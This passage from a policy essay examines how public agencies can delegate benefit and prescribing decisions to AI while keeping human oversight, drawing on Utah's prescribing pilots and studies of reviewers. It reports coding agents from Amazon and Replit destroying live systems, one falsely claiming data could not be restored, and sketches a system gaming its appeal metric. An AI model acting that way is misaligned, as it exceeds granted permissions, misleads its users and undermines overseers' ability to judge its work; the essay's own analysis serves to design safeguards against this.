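A high volume of cases is a good reason to let software decide them without a person, but a weaker reason to let it change the procedure. No team could check 10,000 claims a day, but a few experienced people could check the handful of procedural changes an office needs each week. Chandel's delays were in the review of new algorithms, so a faster review team might have solved much of the problem. An AI agent could propose hundreds of small changes a day, but the office could have it combine them into one new version a week.

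When a system corrects itself quickly, bad corrections also spread quickly. If the system misread the overturned refusals and began to ignore all overtime, not just old back pay, it would overpay thousands of people by the evening, and the office might later demand the money back.

An emergency is a reason to let software stop making the affected decisions, but much less often a reason to let it write a new rule. In the back-pay case, the system can prevent most of the harm without rewriting the formula. It can pass claims that include back pay to officials instead of refusing them, while the office keeps paying existing claimants. The lawyers can then take six weeks over the formula without anyone losing an existing supplement. The corrupted payroll file calls for the same response.

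The argument about delay also depends on poorer people caring most about speed, but the welfare claimants Dong and colleagues surveyed gave it less weight than other people did. However, those claimants were already receiving a benefit, so their answers are weak evidence of how much speed matters to someone facing eviction while a first claim is pending.

### When a system judges its own success

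A system that improves itself needs a measure of improvement, and it may score well on that measure in ways nobody wanted. If the measure counts only defects, for example, deleting a program scores well. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an accident in December 2025 involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon had assigned Kiro to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. Kiro deleted the live system and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China.

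An outage is at least obvious, but in a benefits office the same problem could look like progress. For example, a hypothetical system might test different refusal letters to reduce the share of refusals that officials overturn on appeal.

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals | 100 | 40 |
| Successful appeals | 60 | 24 |
| Refusals overturned | 6.0% | 2.4% |

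Letter B is longer and harder to read. The system adopts it because the share of its decisions that are overturned has fallen by more than half, although the decisions are no more accurate. The share fell because 36 more wrongly refused people gave up. Many of them probably read the official language poorly or cannot take a morning off work.

The office can answer this objection by having staff, rather than the system, measure how many refusals are wrong. If staff re-examine a random sample of refusals, as they did for the baseline, they will find that 8% are wrong under either letter. The system must not be able to choose the sample, alter the results or adjust its decisions only for the sampled claims. This works only if people have already decided the programme's aim, and therefore what counts as a correct decision.

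### Who answers when responsibility scatters

Medsker and Virmani argue that AI agents create an "accountability vacuum". Many people contribute to an agent's action, and none of them controls all of it. The agent may finish before anyone can intervene, and legal responsibility depends on finding a person who made a decision. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and had not extended it to the agent.

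Adding a human reviewer can make this worse. Medsker and Virmani think a required approval often protects the organisation, because the reviewer takes the blame for an action they had neither the information nor the time to stop. They call such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Self-management also allows an AI system to set limits that no person chose. The agent in the rent supplement office shortened employers' time to reply from five days to two. An engineer had given it permission to adjust waiting times, and a manager had set the target for processing speed, but neither of them chose the two-day limit.

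But institutions can prevent much of this scattering of responsibility. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. Medsker and Virmani consider the case unusual because it involved one identifiable victim, a simple cause and a tribunal able to hear it.

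Legislators can make such cases less unusual in public services by making the agency liable for every decision issued in its name, whichever version of the software produced it. The cleaner then doesn't have to find out who caused the mistake. Liability determines who pays, but explaining the decision still requires a record of every change to the software.

Software has to record its actions as it takes them. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a database and then told its user that a rollback would not work, but the user managed to recover the data. An explanation an agent gives afterwards is therefore poor evidence. Without records made at the time, scattered responsibility is a conclusive objection to letting a system manage itself. The objection is much weaker when each version of the system has a dated record and a named official who must answer for it.

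### Whether people could take the decisions back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) objects more broadly that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which people can withhold. If AI systems gradually replace that work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if each replacement was sensible and no system disobeyed. For example, caseworkers who think a new rule is cruel can protest, tell a journalist or resign, but a ministry that no longer needs caseworkers can ignore them.

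One reply is that officials have also used their independence against disadvantaged people, as some lenders did when they chose whose pandemic loans to process. Automating rent supplements in one office will not disempower a country, but the argument concerns the combined effect of many such decisions. A benefits office can't settle that question for a whole state, though it can keep its own delegation reversible.

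Loss of skill is the more immediate problem. Methnani and colleagues point out that people who no longer do a task lose the ability to do it and their awareness of what is happening, so they are badly prepared to take over when the system fails. An office can slow this loss by having officials decide a random 5% of claims from start to finish. If it receives 10,000 claims a month and each takes half an hour, this takes 250 hours a month, the work of fewer than two full-time people. These decisions also provide an up-to-date baseline.

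But two people can't take over from the software, because deciding all 10,000 claims would take 5,000 hours a month, or more than 30 officials. The office also needs a plan for finding and training those officials, and a rule that payments continue in the meantime. If it can't put either in place, the delegation is close to permanent, and the minister who approves it should treat it that way.

### Levels of autonomy

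Mitchell and co-authors argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people increase as they give up more control to an agent. They oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

Controlled self-management is on the permitted side of that line as long as its limits hold. Keeping control also has risks. In the back-pay example, 840 people lost their supplement while lawyers reviewed the correction. Mitchell and co-authors' argument is strongest where a mistake is large and permanent, and weakest where the system can only postpone a refusal.

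Engineers have long used scales to describe the options between full human control and none. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale in 1978. In its middle steps, a computer acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it in time, or acts and reports afterwards. Methnani and colleagues use the now common terms "in the loop" for a person who takes part in every decision, "on the loop" for one who supervises and steps in when necessary, and "out of the loop" for one who does neither.

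*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) matches an AI system's autonomy to the risk of the task. The system may decide alone on routine tasks such as data entry, may propose decisions under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and may only support a human decision where the risk is high. This is a sensible starting point, but people have to agree on which tasks are routine.

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a state-approved pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. State officials described the renewals as routine. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) replied that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients could otherwise remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system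 went live, and it called for an immediate suspension. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer about the risk to patients in April, but the pilot was meant to reduce physician review later, and the board's objection applied to those later stages. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals before approval.

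A single level of autonomy can also hide a system's most important power. A system might need approval for every refusal but be free to change which claims it sends for approval. An office should therefore set one level for deciding cases and a second, normally lower, level for changing the procedure.

### Letting the level vary

Under variable autonomy, how much a system can do on its own depends on the circumstances. Methnani and colleagues explain that designers must decide which of the system's powers can change, who may change them, and what triggers a change. These powers may include the actions the system can take, the number of tasks it handles, and the information it can use.

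Methnani and colleagues apply this to the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending software came from Goldman Sachs. Some men received much higher credit limits than their wives, even where the wife had a better credit score. Staff could only tell customers that an algorithm had decided, and Apple made applicants wait six months before they could appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Because a person could not have supervised every credit decision, Methnani and colleagues suggest that a trained employee should be able to take over a contested decision, understand it and correct the fault for other applicants too.

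Utah's prescribing pilots use variable autonomy to limit harm after a serious incident. After a severe side effect, a data breach or a critical failure, the company must notify the state within 24 hours. The system then stops prescribing alone, and physicians review every case again, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A return to full review works only if enough physicians are available. If a service issues 5,000 prescriptions a month and physicians normally check a tenth of them, full review immediately raises their monthly workload from 500 cases to 5,000. Methnani and colleagues warn designers not to assume that a person will respond to a request to take over. The system therefore needs a safe default for when nobody does. In the rent supplement office, that default would be to keep paying existing claimants.

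Either the software or a person should be able to lower the software's level of authority, but only a person should be able to raise it. Some claimants wait longer if the software lowers its authority without good reason, but if it raises its authority without good reason, the limits no longer constrain it.

### Letting the system grant but not refuse

Doctronic's system either recommends renewing a prescription or refers the request to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

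For every 1,000 requests, that is about 65 recommended renewals that the first physician did not accept and 87 unnecessary referrals. The 65 matter more because a wrong renewal could harm the patient, whereas an unnecessary referral takes some of their time. In most of these renewal cases, the first physician had asked for more information, which a second physician usually thought unnecessary. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

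Mistakenly refusing a rent supplement does more harm than mistakenly approving one, so automating only approvals suits benefits better than medicine. It doesn't suit scarce public housing at all, because giving a home to one applicant means denying it to another.

Even a system that can only grant benefits, not refuse them, can leave disadvantaged groups behind. Suppose 8,000 salaried people and 2,000 irregular workers apply to renew their supplements, and officials used to clear all 10,000 claims in four weeks. The system now immediately approves 85% of the salaried people but only 50% of the irregular workers, because their records are harder to read. It passes the remaining claims to staff, 1,200 from salaried people and 1,000 from irregular workers.

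| Staff the office keeps | Time to clear the 2,200 referred claims |
|---|---|
| All | Less than 1 week |
| 22% | 4 weeks |
| 10% | Nearly 9 weeks |

If the office keeps all its staff, everyone gets a faster decision. If it cuts staff in proportion to the drop in work, half of the irregular workers gain nothing, compared with 15% of salaried people. If it cuts further, people the system could not approve wait more than twice as long as before automation. Because the system has refused nobody, a report on wrongful refusals would show no disparity.

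A grant-only system that manages itself can also refuse people indirectly, by raising its standard for approval until most irregular workers end up in a queue that nobody is clearing. The office should therefore limit changes to the referral rate as strictly as it would limit refusals.

### Limits that the system cannot change

In October 2026 Utah allowed a system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, not just renewals. The system can choose only from a list of creams and gels, and cannot order tablets or isotretinoin, a drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The model could still misjudge a photograph, but it can prescribe only drugs that the state has already accepted as low-risk.

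Limits like these have to be built into the system. The Replit agent wiped the database even though it had been told not to touch live data. Medsker and Virmani point out that an agent can disregard such an instruction, whereas removing its permission to write to the database would have made the deletion impossible. They also recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A benefits agent that needs to read payroll records should not be able to edit them.

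The same approach can limit changes of procedure. For the rent supplement, an office might divide them like this:

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Switch to a backup when the payroll database fails | The system, at once |
| Stop deciding a type of claim that officials keep overturning, and pass those claims to staff | The system, at once |
| Give employers more time to reply, up to 15 days | The system, at once, while payments continue |
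| Give employers less time to reply | A named official, after a test of the effect on each group |
| Raise or lower the standard for automatic approval | A named official, after the same test |
| Change the earnings limit | The legislature |
| Change the system's targets, its records or this table | People only |

The first three changes leave existing payments in place, so the office can review them afterwards. The last row corresponds to what Wei calls meta-governance, the control of the governing arrangement itself. People have to keep this control because the system could otherwise remove all the other limits.

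The office should limit the total change from the procedure that people last approved, as well as the size of each change. Suppose the system may lower the approval standard by 1% at a time to clear a backlog. Each step would be within the limit, but 50 steps would lower the standard by about 40%.

Such a table takes longer to write than a general permission to improve the service, and it will sometimes block a good idea. A system might find that more employers answer when a shorter reply period is combined with a telephone call. Under this table, it would have to propose the change and wait for an official to test it, so some claimants would miss a few weeks of better service. That delay seems acceptable in exchange for knowing who shortened the period.

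### Staged release in Utah

Utah also gives Nolla's system its authority in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
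| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a referral or side effect |

To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. The state office adds that the system must not have missed any of the fixed rules that exclude patients. It says missing a target stops the advance rather than extending the schedule.

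The pilot deals with scattered responsibility more directly than most. Each prescription carries the name and licence of a physician. The company must insure itself against harm to patients or be able to cover the cost, its terms of use can't broadly disclaim liability, and patients keep their right to sue. A patient who suffers harm therefore knows whom to pursue. The named physician, however, is close to what Elish meant by a crumple zone, because by the third stage most prescriptions will carry that physician's name without any physician having reviewed them. Insurance and company liability are sounder protections because they don't depend on the assumption that a physician reviewed each prescription.

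*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, who expects AI to matter most where people would otherwise go without care. This is plausible because Nolla charges $4.99 a month and requires no clinic visit, although patients need a suitable phone and must complete an online questionnaire. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, is one of several experts who accept AI prescribing in principle but think it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

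There is still little evidence that such pilots help people with poor access to care. About three months into the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. People had mentioned advantages such as service in several languages and at any hour. The office planned to study outcomes for particular groups of patients in later phases. Checking safety before benefits is reasonable, but reviewers could record safety outcomes by group from the first patient.

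### What a clean record proves

A system can have a perfect record in its first cases and still make serious mistakes. If its true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as about 0.6%. These upper limits are much higher for a group that makes up only a tenth of the patients.

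| Cases without an error | Upper bound for everyone | Cases from the smaller group | Upper bound for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 50 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 500 | 0.6% |

These are the highest error rates the evidence can't rule out, and the true rates may be far lower. But a system that is given autonomy based on its total number of cases has always passed a weaker test for small groups. Nolla's app grades acne from photographs, and inflammation looks different on darker skin. If a tenth of the first 500 patients have dark skin, a perfect record would still leave open an error rate of up to 6% among them. Early users may also differ from the people who most need the app, so the share could be smaller than a tenth.

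The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, each bound roughly doubles.

Utah's actual standard, 95% agreement over 500 cases, makes the problem worse because it allows 25 disagreements. If all 25 involved one group of 50 patients, physicians would have rejected half of that group's prescriptions and none of anyone else's, and the system would still pass. Whether a system passes also depends on how the pilot counts agreement. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of Nolla's target, but the figure rises to 97% if approval by either the first or the second physician counts.

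The state has already changed one rule to deal with a problem of this kind. Doctronic's system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. With ten equally common groups, the old rule could have let all of them advance after about 25 prescriptions each. Even if none of those 25 contained an error, the upper bound on a group's error rate would be 11%, compared with 1.2% after 250 error-free prescriptions under the new rule.

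An office could apply the same rule to groups of people, but smaller groups would wait longer for instant decisions. If irregular workers make up a tenth of claimants and the system must decide 500 of their claims correctly before it works alone for them, salaried people will get instant decisions long before irregular workers do. The office can shorten the gap by choosing more irregular workers for the first stage and by running the system on their past claims. Until it has enough cases, it can keep human review for that group and continue paying people while they wait, because slower service with continued payment usually does less harm than an untested decision.

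Changes to the system reset the count. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more medicines, now that physicians have found many referrals too cautious. That may be an improvement, but physicians checked the cautious version, and its record is weak evidence about a version that approves more. The same applies when a system tunes itself. An office that receives 100 claims a week from irregular workers needs five weeks to collect 500. If the system changes its method for deciding those claims each week, no version will last long enough to pass the test for them.

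## Giving human reviewers real power over decisions

Utah's prescribing pilots rely on physicians to catch the system's mistakes, and a rent supplement office would rely on its officials to do the same. But a reviewer can protect the cleaner from a wrongful refusal only if they have time to look at the case, notice the error, know enough to correct it and are free to disagree with the system.

Suppose the reviewer sees a refusal that gives the cleaner's average earnings as 5,200. The arithmetic is correct, so the refusal looks fine unless the reviewer opens the payslips, finds the back pay and knows how the law treats it. Even then, they may let the refusal stand if their manager counts every override as a delay. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a multidisciplinary framework, likewise argues that catching errors depends on how easy they are to detect, how capable the overseer is and whether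 the available interventions work.

AI agents make errors harder to notice. An agent that closed the cleaner's claim because the employer didn't reply would produce a tidy letter about missing evidence, and only the record of its steps would show what went wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise agents while they work. Researchers have little evidence of how well people do this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study real workplaces. The most informative experiments involve simpler systems that give a person a score or a recommendation.

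### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether reviewers would resist a discriminatory AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how 528 people in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants, adding numbers for five minutes as a test of work and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good worker or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

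Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Those with a model could see how much weight it gave each characteristic, and the researchers told users of the generic models that relying on them might lead to discrimination. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

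The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, though they didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed which applicants benefited.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
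| Fair AI | The bias disappeared | The bias did not shrink |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Participants' own preferences affected their choices to the same extent in all three conditions. The fair models therefore neither made it easier for people to act on their prejudices, which some researchers had feared, nor stopped them from doing so.

The participants had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%. Most participants would have earned more by always following either kind. A benefits official gets no such bonus, but a target for cases closed per day can create a similar incentive.

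In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out, so they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had judged better. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but officials have a similar problem, because they seldom learn what happened to people whose claims they refused.

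### A bias that no single case reveals

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. An attentive participant therefore had to choose either mostly white or mostly non-white candidates.

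Participants worked alone in the first round. In three later rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The results for the better-paid jobs were as follows.

| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
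| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ statistically significantly from the AI's. Distrusting the AI's recommendations gave participants limited protection against their influence. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, advice to choose only non-white candidates still lowered the chance of choosing mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

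The participants came from an online survey platform, and no real applicant's job was at stake. They also had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the candidates were equally good. Using the AI to break a tie is reasonable in any one round, and the bias appears only across many rounds. Similarly, an official may have a sensible reason each time they accept the system's flag on an irregular worker's payslips, and still pass on a disparity that only someone comparing the totals can see.

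Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. These participants seemed to choose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This result is too weak for an office to rely on bias training as its safeguard.

### Child-welfare workers who corrected a tool

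Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did better. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares their decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child its screening tool rated as high-risk. The comparison covers reports that workers could close without an investigation.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
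|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when workers used it. Using the tool alone would have led to more investigations of children of both races, but that doesn't explain the wider gap. The gap when workers used the tool was similar to the gap before it was introduced, so the workers mostly kept the tool from widening it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a larger improvement.

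It is less clear whether the workers also made more accurate decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than the workers. After the county supplied better data, the workers were right 2 points more often, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures can settle the question. Workers in the county also overrode many wrong scores caused by a fault in the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied those decisions, did not find that workers' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would have added to past injustice.

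The Colorado trial, in which a risk score helped social workers protect children from injury, best shows what such workers have that participants in the other experiments lacked. Grimon and Mills report that teams heard the whole new allegation, which the tool did not use, before anyone looked up the score. In training, they had worked through cases in which the score would mislead them. For example, a child with no history might have a low score, but the law required an investigation if the allegation was clearly of sexual abuse. The team's decision had to be unanimous, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring the score.

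In the European experiment, by contrast, the researchers deliberately gave the AI only information that the professionals could also see. The résumé screeners worked alone, under a short time limit, with nothing to distinguish the candidates. Neither group knew anything relevant that the AI didn't.

Grimon and Mills found that gains were largest in complicated cases and that larger teams did more to reduce disparities. This fits the explanation that people correct a tool when they have better information and colleagues to consult, but no one has tested these two conditions separately. For the rent supplement, the office should at least let reviewers telephone the cleaner and the employer, because a reviewer who can only reread the file the system used will usually reach the same answer.

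### When review protects the institution

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring a human reviewer may not help and can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict only decisions made with no human involvement, so an agency can often avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. The others emphasise human discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green found that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad.

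Reviewing an algorithm's predictions may be an unreasonable task for staff when the agency adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than they do. Letting reviewers override the algorithm can also add bias. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

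Green mainly objects that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS reoffending score in sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of its known problems. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change a sentence, and that if it may, a list of warnings doesn't remove its errors.

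Reviewers can also become what Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the chief of police blamed the investigators, who had done poor work but had not chosen the system. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

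Green would therefore make institutions justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come first from experiments with members of the public and then from tests with the agency's own staff. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology in this way. If an algorithm is safe only when people override it often, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

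Since Green wrote in 2021, the Colorado results have provided good evidence that people can improve on a tool. They don't undermine the proposal, because the county learned this by running a trial, but they do suggest caution about drawing conclusions from experiments with members of the public. The résumé screeners' poor results are weak evidence of how a trained team with more information than the tool would perform, so an office should put most of its effort into testing its own officials on its own past claims.

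Part of Green's argument would hold even if tests showed that reviewers caught every error. Their success would make it harder to argue that an institution shouldn't use a system at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to scoring every welfare applicant for suspicion, and better reviewers would not have resolved that objection.

### What effective oversight requires

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out four conditions for effective oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The conditions come from a 2024 study by Sterz and co-authors.

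Reviewers with the power to intervene may not be free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

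Giving reviewers more information doesn't always help either. In an experiment the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. A short statement that the cleaner's "average earnings exceed the limit" could mislead a reviewer in the same way, whereas the payslips behind the average would show the back pay.

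Human oversight of Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because reviewers lacked the right intentions. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees could stop a wrong notice, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. Assessing managers on speed, as the UAE government plans to do, risks giving reviewers the same incentive to skip proper review.

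The EDPS makes the organisation responsible for meeting most of these conditions. It recommends secure jobs, enough time for each review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, and few offices have calculated how much extra time they can spare.

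### Forty-two seconds per case

Suppose the rent supplement system makes 6,000 decisions a day, and the office has ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on reviews. Together they have 70 hours, or 42 seconds per decision. The résumé screeners had slightly more time, 48 seconds per résumé, and in 15% of rounds they still chose the plainly unqualified candidate. (Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds from their results.) In 42 seconds, a reviewer has time to check that a letter has the right name, but not to open three payslips and telephone an employer.

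If a proper review takes ten minutes, the team can review 420 decisions a day, or 7% of the total. Reviewing all of them would take 143 people. The office therefore has to choose which 7% to review, and that choice affects who gets the errors in their case corrected.

Suppose 600 of the 6,000 decisions are refusals, 450 for salaried people and 150 for irregular workers. The system is wrong in 27 of the salaried refusals and 30 of the irregular ones. It also wrongly approves 108 claims, 9 of them from irregular workers, who make 600 claims in all. If reviewers recognise every error they see, they would find about this many a day:

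| Cases the team reviews | Wrong refusals, salaried (of 27) | Wrong refusals, irregular (of 30) | Wrong approvals (of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusals | 19 | 21 | 0 |
| Random decisions of all kinds | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Random claims from irregular workers | 0 | 21 | 6 |
| All irregular workers' refusals, then random salaried refusals | 16 | 30 | 0 |

Random checks across all decisions correct very few wrongful refusals, because most of the 420 cases are sound approvals. Reviewing only irregular workers' claims helps them no more than reviewing refusals in general, and gives salaried people no help. The last option finds the most wrongful refusals, 46 of the 57, because it starts where errors are most common. Some salaried claimants may object to the order. The office can answer that the order follows the measured error rate, but it must change the order if the rate changes. It should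 also check that the law allows it to select cases this way.

The office still needs random checks to learn where errors are most common. If reviewers look only at refusals, they won't discover that the system has started to approve claims with forged payslips. The office could set aside 60 of the 420 daily reviews for random decisions, 30 from each group. This would give it 600 cases per group in a month of 20 working days, but reviewers would correct three or four fewer refusals a day.

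Small groups need their own share of the sample for the same reason. If 1% of claims come from people whose identity documents the system often misreads, a daily sample of 60 random decisions would include someone from that group less than half the time. The EDPS adds that people outside a sample may suffer errors nobody notices, and that a review after the decision comes too late to prevent harm.

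The office can solve both problems for refusals by hiring more reviewers. Six hundred refusals at ten minutes each take 100 hours, so 15 reviewers could examine every refusal before it takes effect, and existing claimants would keep their payments in the meantime. Hiring five more people would protect claimants much better than asking ten to glance at every decision. If the system may only approve claims, people already do this work, and the office needs the same 15 reviewers.

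### Testing the reviewers

How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they review it. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the tool was right 95% of the time, the 5% of recommendations that officers rejected could have included all of its errors or none of them.

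An office can test whether reviewers catch errors by placing known errors among their cases. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits office could use old claims for which experienced staff have established the right answer. Half should be wrongful refusals and half correct ones, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything. Reviewers should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones, and no test result should reach a real claimant.

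If 5% of the 420 daily reviews are tests, they take up half of one reviewer's day. In a month, each reviewer would see 42 tests, including 21 wrongful refusals. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 18 from one who catches 6, but not one who catches 15 from one who catches 13. Across the team, the tests would include about 105 wrongful refusals of salaried workers and 105 of irregular workers. If reviewers catch around 70% on average, the office could reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in catch rates between the two groups of workers.

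The tests contain only kinds of error the office already knows about. To look for others, the office can have two officials decide some live claims without seeing each other's answer or the system's. Disagreements would show where the law is unclear or where the system makes a mistake nobody has noticed. The office could also give different reviewers the same claim with only the claimant's name or type of work changed, to see whether they treat groups differently.

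Green recommends keeping records of overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Each record should include the system's decision, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the time spent, with group membership kept in a separate file. But equal override rates don't prove equal treatment. Suppose reviewers examine all 600 refusals and correctly overturn 6% in each group, 27 for salaried people and 9 for irregular workers. They have found every wrongful refusal of a salaried person, but 21 of the 30 wrongly refused irregular workers still have no supplement. The office can detect this only by comparing the overrides with the test results and the random checks.

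EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would give them the feedback that the hiring and banking professionals lacked. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors even with enough time and training, the office should stop counting their review as a safeguard and stop delegating the decision to the system. It should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it without reading the files.

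## Notice, reasons and appeal for the people affected

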